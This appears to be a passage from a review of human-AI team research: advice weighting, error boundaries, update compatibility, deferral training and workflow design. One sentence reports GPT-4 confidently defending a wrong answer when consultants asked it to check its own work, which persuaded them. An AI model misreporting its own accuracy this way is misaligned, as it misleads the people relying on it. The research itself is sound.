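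The formulas in both papers imply a limit on automation. An AI can overtake a person who adds the two signals only if it has more than half of that person's evidence. If it never gets that much, the person continues to help, however capable the AI becomes. The earlier paper allows for cues that the AI cannot access and notes that overlap can change when new sensors or ways of working alter who sees what.

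Low trust removes this protection. If a person gives the AI 0.285 of the rational weight, as in ChatBench, the AI alone outperforms the team once it is about 2.3 times as capable as the person, even if they share no evidence. If the person alone is right 76% of the time, an AI that capable is right about 86% of the time. People with valuable private information can therefore make a team worse than its AI if they give the AI too little weight.

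### Choosing between aggregation and advice

Kong and colleagues suggest withholding the AI's output when the AI is weak, showing it to the person when the team would do best, and automating once the AI alone would do better. In their model, the AI overtakes the team only because the person combines the evidence badly. An organisation could therefore consider a fourth option, aggregation, in which it asks for the person's judgment and uses a formula to combine it with the AI's. With the right weights, the result would be at least as accurate as the AI alone. In the second row of the earlier table, however, the improvement would be less than a tenth of a point, which would rarely justify the person's time.

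Aggregation suits work with many similar cases and reliable outcomes, such as reading routine scans, because past cases can show how much weight to give each partner's judgment. It also keeps the person's errors separate from the AI's, because a person who never sees the AI's output cannot be misled by it, as people in Shi and colleagues' study seem to have been. The weights need updating when the AI or the kind of case changes, and aggregation cannot produce an answer that only a discussion would reach.

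The best argument for advice is that the person may know when the rule does not apply, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. The person can also find a mistake in the AI's reasoning, even if the AI is usually right on that kind of question.

ChatBench provides a direct comparison. Where workers and the AI disagreed, Kong and colleagues replaced the worker's final choice with that of a statistical rule based on the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule followed the AI in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, still slightly below the AI alone. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers, who had read the AI's response, which the rule did not use. These results suggest that advice is more useful when people can recognise the AI's mistakes, and that workers reject too many right answers from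 a stronger AI.

An organisation that records people's judgments before they see the AI's can run the same comparison on its own cases. It can also combine the methods by making the formula's answer the default and letting people override it when they have evidence the formula lacks. It could then check its records to see whether the overrides corrected more errors than they caused.

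## Knowing where the AI fails, and what happens when it is updated

A person deciding whether to override an AI has to predict whether it is wrong about the case in front of them, though an organisation's records can show afterwards whether overriding it was right. An AI's error boundary is the line between the cases it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. A person's beliefs about where that line runs form a mental model of the AI.

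Suppose a program predicts which patients will return to hospital within a month, and is right 90% of the time. A doctor who knows only that figure has no reason to override one answer rather than another. But if the doctor also knows that most of the errors concern older patients with high blood pressure, he or she can examine those patients closely and accept the program's answer for the rest. This helps only if the doctor does better than the program on the patients examined.

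### Learning when to trust Marvin

Bansal and colleagues studied how people learn an AI's error boundary in *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Mental Models in Human-AI Team Performance* (2019). Online workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes moved along an assembly line. An AI recommended labelling each object as defective or not defective. The worker could accept the label or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer. Accepting a right label earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

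The game assigned defects by a random rule, and workers were not supposed to learn to spot them. They could earn a high score only by learning when to trust Marvin. With these rewards, accepting a label earns money on average only if the label has more than an 80% chance of being right. If Marvin is right exactly 80% of the time, always accepting and always computing both earn nothing on average, but a worker who knows the error boundary earns 4 cents on every label Marvin gets right.

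In one worker's case, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. After an early loss, the worker stopped accepting Marvin's labels for small red circles but kept losing money on small blue ones. The worker then learned to reject the labels for blue ones, mistakenly accepted another for a red one, and treated all small circles alike only after about 45 rounds.

Teams scored higher when the AI's error boundary was simple. Workers did better when all of Marvin's errors involved one combination of features, such as red squares, than when they involved two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores fell when objects had more visible features, which gave workers more possible explanations to consider. But adding conditions to a single combination raised scores, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. They conclude that two AIs with the same accuracy can produce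 different team scores.

Predictable errors also helped workers make better choices. When Marvin failed only on objects that fitted the pattern, workers' decisions improved over time, even if it labelled some of those objects correctly. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of the others, the share of workers making the best choice stayed close to half. Random errors also lower the score that even a perfectly informed worker can reach, because accepting a label with a 15% chance of being wrong earns 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents for a label that is certainly right.

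The study had 25 workers in each condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam. This may also have removed honest workers who never found the pattern, so the results could overstate how easily people learn. The results may also depend on the feedback that workers received after every object. When Berger and colleagues compared experiments, the benefit of explanations seemed to depend on such feedback.

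The results suggest that a developer choosing between two equally accurate models should prefer the one with more predictable errors. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that predictability may even be worth a slight loss of accuracy.

### When an update moves the boundary

A person's mental model of an AI can become wrong when the AI changes. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a companion to the Marvin study, used the same game but updated Marvin, which was initially right 80% of the time. Team scores rose when an update made Marvin more accurate and what workers had learned about it still held. When a more accurate version had a different error boundary, teams did worse than they would have with the old version, because workers had to learn the boundary again.

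An update is backward compatible if the new version still gets right what the old version got right. The compatibility score measures how far this holds:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right.

Suppose the old Marvin is right about 80 of 100 objects and wrong about the 20 small circles. Update A gets all the small circles right but mislabels ten large squares that the old version labelled correctly. Update B gets five of the small circles right and makes no new errors. The table shows what a worker would earn under the game's rewards.

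| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right labels out of 100 | 80 | 90 | 85 |
| Compatibility with old version | – | 87.5% | 100% |
| Earnings if the worker follows the old boundary | $3.20 | $1.20 | $3.20 |
| Earnings if the worker knows the new boundary | $3.20 | $3.60 | $3.40 |

A worker who follows the old boundary accepts the AI's label for everything except small circles. With update A, the worker accepts 70 right labels and 10 wrong ones, earning $2.80 and losing $1.60. The worker also gains nothing from the improvement on small circles, because they still press "compute" for those.

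Update A is the better choice if the worker can learn its boundary quickly and use it for a long time. If the worker follows the old boundary for 100 objects while learning the new one, they lose $2.00 compared with the old version. They then gain 40 cents per 100 objects, so they need another 500 objects to recover the loss. If another incompatible update arrives before then, they may never recover it.

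Developers can make updates more compatible by adding a penalty when they train the new version:

training loss = loss on all cases + λ × loss on cases the old version got right.

An error on a case that the old version got right therefore counts 1 + λ times. If the loss is the number of errors, update A has a loss of 10 + 10λ and update B has a loss of 15, so training favours B when λ is above 0.5. The companion work simulated such updates in three high-stakes domains and found that developers can trade accuracy against compatibility by changing λ. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user, which makes sense because people who see different cases learn to trust the AI on different things.

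### Right answers that language models lose

A "negative flip" is engineers' term for a case that the old version gets right and the new one gets wrong. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) counted these flips in five updates of small open language models. In one flip, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The table gives results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. "Lost" is the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong, which equals one minus the compatibility score.

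| Update | MMLU-Pro gain (points) | MMLU-Pro lost | GSM8K gain (points) | GSM8K lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +2.1 | 29.3% | +3.1 | 2.6% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | −0.6 | 29.1% | +4.8 | 8.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +1.8 | 28.3% | +12.7 | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +8.2 | 27.4% | +9.2 | 4.2% |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +14.2 | 24.7% | +35.6 | 4.9% |

On MMLU-Pro, even Gemma 2, which scored 14 points higher than Gemma 1.1, got a quarter of the questions wrong that Gemma 1.1 had answered correctly. Some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, however. Gemma 1.1 was right only 29% of the time on questions with up to ten options. If it guessed at random whenever it did not know the answer, luck would account for about a quarter of its correct answers. The smaller losses on GSM8K, where most of the old models were much more accurate, are consistent with this.

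Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, reduced the role of chance by asking each model 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it was reliably better on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worse on 10.3%. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, with 15.3% of questions reliably better and 12.7% reliably worse, although a further check could not rule out chance as the cause of Qwen's losses. For Llama, a quarter of the changes found by asking each question only once were noise, and 42% of the reliable changes went undetected.

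Losses matter more to users when they are concentrated in one subject, because people can learn to trust a model on physics more easily than on a particular question. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics while improving at law, economics and psychology, and Qwen 3 got worse only at law. A lawyer who switched to Qwen 3 because of its higher overall score would have received worse answers about law.

These studies cover models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems, so their loss rates may not apply to those systems. Large hosted models can also get worse at particular tasks. Cacioli cites a finding that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023.

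### Attempts to keep the old answers

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) reduced these losses by training an adapter, a small set of weights added to the new model. Where the adapted model predicts the next piece of text wrongly, training pulls it towards the old model's prediction, and elsewhere towards that of the new model without the adapter. In an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the method cut the share of the old model's right answers that were lost on a test of everyday language understanding from about 14% to 8%, and raised accuracy from 73% to 80%.

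The method reduced negative flips much less when the new model was far better than the old one. An old model that is often wrong is a poor guide to which answers to keep. In an update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, which more than doubled accuracy on the same test, the method reduced negative flips by only 5%, and in the next Phi update it slightly increased them.

Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that a new model should keep its predecessor's wrong answers when it cannot correct them, because users may have learned to cope with familiar mistakes. The compatibility score does not capture this because it counts only right answers. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses a different reason that updates can turn right answers wrong in image classifiers. Adding new categories can narrow the margin by which a classifier scores the right category above the others,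 so a slight shift can change its answer.

Another option is to keep the old model and send it the questions that the new one seems likely to get wrong. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of questions in three updates. Accuracy rose by 1.8 percentage points in one, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third. The gain amounted to only three of 164 programming problems, and the researchers chose the signals used to flag risky questions after seeing the results. No signal worked well for every task and update. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions, but on programming problems, comparing the probabilities that the old and new models assigned to the same answer often helped.

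None of these studies tested whether keeping old answers helps people work with the model. The Marvin experiments suggest that it should, but workers in those experiments could learn a simple error boundary before an update changed it. Moving the boundary may do less harm to users who never knew where a language model was reliable.

### How well people predict a language model's failures

A language model's error boundary is harder to learn than Marvin's. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026), in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, describe models that could write a poem in Spanish but not one of exactly 25 words. They also point out that the boundary keeps moving, so newer models may manage both. They describe an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants using GPT-4 did better than those without it on tasks within the model's abilities, but worse on tasks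 beyond them.

People usually judge a model from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgments. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they kept their original estimate. When they changed it, the changes were regular enough for a computer model to predict.

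Such generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not the easier single-variable kind. A user might correctly use the first model only for arithmetic, but assume that the second can do all three. If the three kinds of question are equally common, the first model is right every time it is used and the second only two-thirds of the time.

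Vafa and colleagues used their data to estimate which questions people would give to real models. When mistakes mattered a lot, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones on those questions, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The participants saw only one answer each time, from an unnamed model, so the results are evidence about first impressions and do not show how well regular users learn a model's limits.

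### Teaching people the boundary

Developers can describe an AI's weaknesses to users rather than leave users to discover them. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes telling people how an AI performs on particular groups of cases. Mozannar and colleagues automated the process the same year. Their method groups cases on which people and the AI perform differently, uses a language model to describe each group, and teaches users the descriptions with practice questions. The teaching improved people's accuracy when they worked with an image-recognition system, but not when they answered test questions with GPT-3.5.

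Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why it failed with GPT-3.5. Poor descriptions were one likely reason. When the researchers tested the 2023 method on failure patterns they already knew, its descriptions scored at most 3.25 out of 5 for how well they matched those patterns. Showing a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better.

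Team accuracy may also not reflect what people learn, because someone can correctly predict that the AI will fail and still not know the answer. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 questions, taught them the 2023 descriptions, and asked again. Eighteen became better at predicting when the model would fail, and the average improvement was large, at 0.88 standard deviations. The evidence is limited because participants saw the same questions both times, there was no untaught group for comparison, and many participants were doctoral students in language technology.

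Participants got worse at predicting the model's failures in some subjects, which the average does not show. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts and from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but it fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not fit. Showing people worked examples of questions that a description fits and questions that it does not might reduce this error, but the study did not test different ways of teaching.

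A more capable model may have fewer weaknesses worth teaching users about. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required, and looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. Excluding one skill on which accuracy was zero, GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. Most of GPT-4o's other errors were on skills at which it was usually right, so a user who avoided it for those skills would have given up at least two right answers for every wrong answer avoided.

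## Dividing the work between people and AI

Knowing where an AI fails improves results only if someone then treats those cases differently. People can make that choice case by case, or an organisation can build it into the workflow by fixing who acts first, what each partner sees and who decides. These are the main arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who acts first | What the person sees before judging | Who decides |
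|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice first | AI | The case and the AI's answer | Person |
| AI advice after a first judgment | Person | The case, then the AI's answer | Person |
| AI as second reader | Both, separately | The case only | A person, if the two disagree |
| Routing by confidence | AI | Only cases on which the AI is unsure | AI or person, depending on the case |
| Fixed subtasks | Set in advance | Their own part of the task | Set in advance |
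| AI under human guidance | AI | The AI's results so far | AI, following the person's guidance |

### Advice before or after the person's own judgment

*From Evidence to Decision*, a 2024 paper on decision aids, summarises earlier experiments on when people see an AI's recommendation. People who saw it first decided faster and felt more confident, but they were more prone to anchoring, or staying too close to the first answer they saw. People who had to give a provisional answer first relied less on wrong recommendations, but experts who did so were also less likely to use the AI's advice when it was more accurate than they were.

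Having people answer before they see the AI's answer can therefore replace overreliance with underreliance. In the original example of 100 cases, the person and the AI disagree 35 times, and the AI is right in 20 of these. Suppose people follow the AI in 80% of disagreements when they see its answer first and in 50% when they answer first, but can't tell in either situation which of its answers are wrong. They would average 79 correct cases when they see the AI's answer first and 77.5 when they answer first, compared with 80 for the AI alone. Answering first helps a team beat the AI only if it makes people better at choosing which of the AI's answers to reject.

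The evidence is mixed on whether the person or the AI should give the first opinion. *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, found that participants relied less on wrong advice when they gave a provisional judgment first. It also cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which this order improved predictions only marginally, and one by Fogliato and colleagues that detected no difference. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians scored 9.9 points higher on diagnosis when an AI gave the first opinion than when they used conventional resources, and 6.8 points higher when it gave the second. The difference between the two orders was not statistically significant. Both gains show only augmentation, meaning that clinicians did better with the AI than without it.

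Order can matter more when there is no right answer to check. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews had more influence on people's attitudes and intentions to buy when they came before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence in either position.

A system could also decide case by case whether the person answers before or after seeing the AI's answer. In a design from *Who Should I Trust* (2023), software estimates how likely the person and the AI are each to be right. If the person is more likely to be right, the software asks for their answer before revealing the AI's. Another version withholds the AI's recommendation in such cases and shows only its explanation. Both versions need a good estimate of the person's accuracy on each case, which may be hard to get.

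### AI as a second reader

A second reader judges the same case separately, and a disagreement prompts another look, as in some forms of cancer screening. In the example, the person and the AI agree on 65 cases and are both right on 60 of them. If another person reviews the 35 disagreements and decides 80% of them correctly, the total number of correct judgments is 88, compared with 80 for the AI alone.

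Like aggregation, this arrangement keeps the two judgments separate, and it shows the reviewer which cases to check. But it misses the five cases in which both judgments are wrong, and it takes a lot of work, because one person reads all 100 cases and another reads 35. Having the original reader settle the disagreements would take less work, but that reader may keep their first answer, as clinicians often did in the datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed.

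### Routing by confidence

Under confidence routing, the AI's answer stands if its confidence is above a threshold, and a person decides the remaining cases. The gain over the AI alone is

gain = share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases).

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested a way to divide fact-checking between people and AI at Google DeepMind. Online raters and an AI with a search engine judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave its most common answer. People decided by majority vote on the 280 sentences, about 15% of the total, for which that share was 62% or less.

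| Method | Accuracy on the 280 sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|---|
| People, majority vote | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| Routing to unaided people | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| Routing to people shown the AI's evidence | 84.5% | 91.3% |

Routing to unaided people produced complementarity, even though people were less accurate than the AI overall. The researchers chose the threshold using the same sentences they report results on, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but routing with a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

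Of the nine ways tested to help raters with the uncertain sentences, only search results with selected quotations clearly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They raised accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but made raters less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

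The benefit of assistance disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%, and routing to unaided people reached 90.3%. Showing raters evidence no longer helped, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced accuracy. Practice may also explain part of the earlier rise from 89.3% to 91.3%, because the unaided ratings came from the first round and the assisted ratings came from a later round open to earlier participants.

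Routing fails if the cases that are hard for the AI are even harder for people. In Xu and colleagues' study, the AI was right on 37.7% of the questions where it was least confident, while unaided people were right on only 28.4% of them. Sending people all of these questions would have lowered accuracy. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy to 38.3%, but on 122 test questions that is less than one more correct answer than the AI gave. People improved by 17.4 points when the AI's answer was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

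An organisation may also want to limit errors among the answers that nobody reviews. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) studies systems in which one AI component proposes an answer and another scores it and gives feedback for a revision. The system releases the first answer that scores above a threshold within a set number of attempts, and otherwise sends the task to an expert. Lowering the threshold or allowing more attempts releases more answers, but the error rate among them can rise or fall.

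Their method therefore asks experts to check a sample of answers before deployment. If a rule released R answers in the sample and experts found B errors, the test calculates

p = probability of at most B errors in R answers if the true error rate is at the limit.

If a system's error rate were at a limit of 5%, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of 59 answers would be p = 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 0.05. Testing many rules at once requires stronger evidence. On questions about financial reports, the share of tasks the system could handle without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts checked more answers, with an error rate of about 1.2% among those released. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores either exceeded the 5% error limit or automated at most 1.3% of tasks.

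This saves expert time but does not show complementarity, because the experts' own judgments define the right answers. The guarantee also applies only while the AI components stay the same, so an update would require new checks. Developers can train a model to decide which cases to defer instead of relying on a confidence score.

People can also decide for themselves when to adopt an AI's answer, as they did when answering questions with AI teammates in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). Teams were right 81.7% of the time, compared with about three-quarters for the best AI on each team and just over a third for people alone. Teams gained mostly by replacing a wrong first guess with a right AI answer, although they sometimes abandoned a correct guess for a wrong AI answer. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI responses.

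### Fixed subtasks

Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance, so there is little evidence about this arrangement. Gonzalez and colleagues predict that teams do better when each member has defined responsibilities that suit their strengths. In their example, an AI scores the risk of loan applications and a loan officer decides the borderline ones. This would improve accuracy only if officers judge borderline applications better than the AI does, and Xu and colleagues' results show that they may not.

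Xu and colleagues also tested dividing questions into subtasks. GPT-5-mini broke each difficult question into parts and answered them, and people answered the parts on which its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the parts into a final answer. Human accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts, 18 on very hard academic questions and 10 on factual questions that required a web search. It did not rise on three sets of questions about deception, probably because the model's subtasks covered the content of a conversation rather than whether someone in it was deceptive. Only about 30 questions or fewer came from each set, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

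A fixed division can also perform badly when conditions change. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* shows this with two programs, a language model and the standard ordering formula. When deliveries were predictable, it worked best to have the model forecast demand and the formula calculate the order. On problems drawn from real sales, this scored 0.537, compared with 0.525 when the model could override the formula. But when delivery times varied and some orders never arrived, the fixed division scored 0.218, compared with 0.385 when the model could override the formula. The formula kept counting lost orders as stock on its way, and no later step could correct this.

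### AI under human guidance

The same paper's classroom experiment compared a person who makes every decision with one who only guides an AI. Its 69 participants managed stock in three simulated problems based on sales of fashion products. Each participant used three modes of working, one per problem, in a random combination. The score was profit as a share of what a shop would earn if it met all demand and had no stock left over.

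| Who sets the order | Help available | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | None | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| Language model | Formula's recommendation, and a person's guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| Person | Formula's and language model's recommendations, with the model's reasoning | 0.534 |

The top score, in the last row, shows complementarity between the person and the language model. However, the "person alone" in that comparison had help from the formula, and the experiment did not test people without any help.

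Guidance may have failed to help because the person had to wait for the next pause and rely on the model to turn general advice into a number. A person who sets the order can correct a mistake at once and choose the exact quantity. The researchers point out that a better model or more frequent guidance could change this result.

Participants caught lost orders that the model missed, and they often changed its recommendations after sudden jumps in demand. They also ordered fewer blazers than it recommended in summer and more as autumn approached. The model could sometimes do all of these things too, using the same kind of reasoning, but people added value because they noticed different instances.

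### How many individuals benefited

To measure directly how many people outperformed both the AI and their own solo score, researchers would need each person's score on the same problem with and without the model, but each participant played each problem only once. The paper instead proves a lower bound:

share of people who benefit ≥ largest value of [A(t) − B(t)] over all scores t.

A(t) is the share of people for whom the better of their solo score and the AI's score is at most t. B(t) is the share who score at most t when they work with the AI. If A(0.5) is 70% and B(0.5) is 30%, then at least the difference, 40% of people, did better with the AI than either they or the AI could have done alone.

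The estimated bounds for the three problems were 60.5%, 30.2% and 35.9%. The average individual gain was clearly positive only on the problem with the highest bound. On the problem with the lowest bound, the estimated average gain was slightly negative. This is possible because the bound depends on how many people gained, not on how much people gained or lost.

The bounds are also less certain than they look, because each is the largest gap between two groups of about 20 people, and random differences between such small groups tend to make that gap too large. The gap would usually be above zero even if nobody had benefited. The results are good evidence that the average team did better, but weaker evidence about how many people did.

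A model that performs well alone may be a poor adviser. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared models that did seven work tasks themselves with models that guided another worker. The best model at doing the tasks was not the best guide on five of the seven, and on three tasks the worker did better without guidance. The benchmark is meant to inform the design of teams of AI agents as well as human-AI teams, so it is only indirect evidence about advice to people.

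### How consultants divided their work

In most offices, nobody prescribes a workflow, and people decide for themselves how much to hand over. Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied this with 244 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictional company's three brands deserved investment. Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, sort the consultants by who chose what to do and who chose how to do it:

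| Style | Share of consultants | Who chose what to do | Who chose how to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 14% | Person | Person |
| Cyborg | 60% | Person | Largely the AI |
| Self-automator | 27% | AI | AI |

Centaurs used the AI for selected parts of the work. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes one who asked the AI how to calculate a market's growth rate and then did the calculation in a spreadsheet. Cyborgs worked back and forth with the AI throughout the task. Self-automators gave it nearly all the work in one or two prompts, and 44% of them submitted its output unchanged.

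Centaurs recommended the right brand most often. Centaurs and cyborgs wrote similarly persuasive memos, while self-automators wrote less persuasive ones. Some cyborgs asked the AI to check its own work, but it confidently defended a wrong answer and convinced them. Asking the same system for a second opinion does not provide the independent check that a separate reader would.

Walsh reports in *3 ways to use AI* that centaurs also deepened their business knowledge and cyborgs learned more about using AI, while self-automators did neither. Self-automating may still have been a sensible choice if speed mattered more than accuracy or learning.

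The consultants chose their own styles, so the study does not show that working like a centaur causes better decisions. Those who already understood the problem may have needed less help and been more likely to reach the right answer anyway. Only about 34 people were centaurs, and the published accounts compare the styles with each other, not with GPT-4 alone. An experiment that assigned styles at random and also scored the AI alone could test whether dividing the work this way produces complementarity.

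## Training AI for the performance of the team

A workflow determines who handles which cases, but it doesn't change the errors the AI makes. Developers can influence those errors by training the AI to improve the team's results instead of its own. Ordinary training makes a model as accurate as possible when it works alone. In a team, some of that accuracy adds nothing, because the person would have handled those cases correctly anyway.

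Suppose a clinic has 100 scans, 60 from older patients and 40 from younger ones, and can choose between two models. The doctor reads the older patients' scans and the model reads the rest. The table shows how many scans each gets right.

| | Older patients (60) | Younger patients (40) | Alone | Team with the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 57 | 20 | 77 | – |
| Model A | 57 | 26 | 83 | 83 |
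| Model B | 45 | 34 | 79 | 91 |

Model A is more accurate alone, but pairing it with the doctor does not improve its accuracy. Model B makes 12 more errors than Model A on older patients, which do not lower the team's accuracy, and 8 fewer on younger patients. The clinic has to choose between them only because neither model is good at both groups. A third model that got 57 and 34 patients right in the two groups would score 91 alone, and this division of work could not improve on that.

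### Advice built around the user's response

Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line experiments studied how people respond to an AI's errors. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues built a response of this kind into training. In their model, a person sees the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepts the answer or solves the case alone. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one costs β points. Solving the case costs a further λ in time and effort. If the person is right with probability a, it pays to accept when

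AI's confidence ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

If the person is always right, β is 1 and λ is 0.5, the threshold is 75%. Below it, the AI's accuracy makes no difference because the person ignores its answer. Training for the team's expected score therefore gives up accuracy below the threshold to produce more right answers above it.

Experiments tested this approach on four real datasets, covering loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. On the hospital data, a linear model's expected team score rose from 0.694 to 0.760, while its accuracy fell only from 88.1% to 87.7%. On the credit risk data, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 48.2%, yet the expected score rose slightly, from 0.487 to 0.500, because the new model was uncertain about every case and left them all to the person. The team's expected score with the more accurate model was therefore lower than the person's score alone.

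These gains might not reach a real user. The expected score rises with the model's confidence, so a right answer counts as 0.6 at 80% confidence and 0.98 at 99%, although either would earn the user 1 point. When Bansal and colleagues counted the points that decisions would actually earn, the new training did worse than ordinary training on all four real datasets, with both types of model they tried. The expected gains also tended to shrink as the penalty for a mistake rose. On the hospital data, the gain was 0.066 with a penalty of 1, 0.008 with a penalty of 3, and zero with a penalty of 5.

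The users were also simulated, and the formula assumes a rational person who is equally accurate on every case and believes the AI's stated confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest modeling users more realistically, such as a driver who decides whether to trust a car's autopilot based on the weather and sun glare.

Hemmer and colleagues tested real people on distorted images and found some evidence that training an AI to do well on cases people find hard can improve the team's performance.

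### Learning to defer

Software can also decide when to involve the person. In an older method called rejection learning, a model withholds its answer when its confidence is low, and each withheld answer carries a fixed penalty. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the error of whoever would decide instead, and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer.

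Training requires three facts about each past case: the data available to the model (x), the right answer (y) and the person's answer (h). From these, the system learns a classifier, m(x), which gives an answer, and a deferral rule, r(x), which is 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model decides. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the joint loss as the team's error rate:

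L(m, r) = average of [(1 − r(x)) × 1(m(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(h ≠ y)].

The expression 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so each case counts only the error of whoever decides it. The best possible rule is to

defer if P(person right | x) ≥ P(model's most likely answer right | x).

Each case should go to whoever is more likely to be right about it. The model should decide a case where it is 60% likely to be right and the person 55%, but the person should decide one where the model is at 85% and the person at 95%. Routing by the model's confidence alone would send the first case to the person and leave the second to the model. If consulting the person takes time or money, the rule subtracts a penalty from the person's chance of being right before comparing the two.

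If developers train the classifier first and add the deferral rule afterwards, the classifier uses some of its capacity on cases that the person will handle. Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the two together. In 200 simulations with two groups of cases and an expert who was good at one of them, it beat separate training by 6.4 percentage points on average. Joint training also needed less data. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of ten categories, it scored 70.1%, against 62.3% for separate training.

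*Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020) tested joint training on recorded answers from volunteers who had sorted galaxies into five classes and from pathologists who had looked, under time pressure, for the spread of breast cancer in slides of lymph nodes. The total loss combined errors with a penalty for consulting people. Joint training helped most when a model had too little capacity to do everything well. In one family of models, it reduced the loss on the galaxies by an average of 39% for the simplest version, but by only about 9% for larger ones. On the cancer slides, the respective reductions were 4.5% and less than 2%.

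In the cancer dataset, about 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group that contained only 10% of the slides. The separately trained model was wrong on 29% of that group, while the jointly trained model made no errors on it. But the jointly trained model made more errors on slides that pathologists almost always got right. The total loss fell by just 2%, and the difficult group had only about 13 of the dataset's 127 slides.

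### Why the joint loss is hard to minimise

Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proved that finding a good classifier and deferral rule together can be very hard, even when each is just a straight boundary through the data. Even if some pair of boundaries makes no errors, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a pair that does noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a standard assumption of complexity theory is false. Without deferral, finding a single boundary that makes no errors is easy when one exists.

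The proof assumes a person who always answers no, so the team answers yes only if the classifier answers yes and the rule does not defer. Training then has to find two boundaries that together enclose exactly the cases where the answer is yes, which is known to be hard. The result is about the worst case, and the same paper gives an exact method that works on problems of moderate size.

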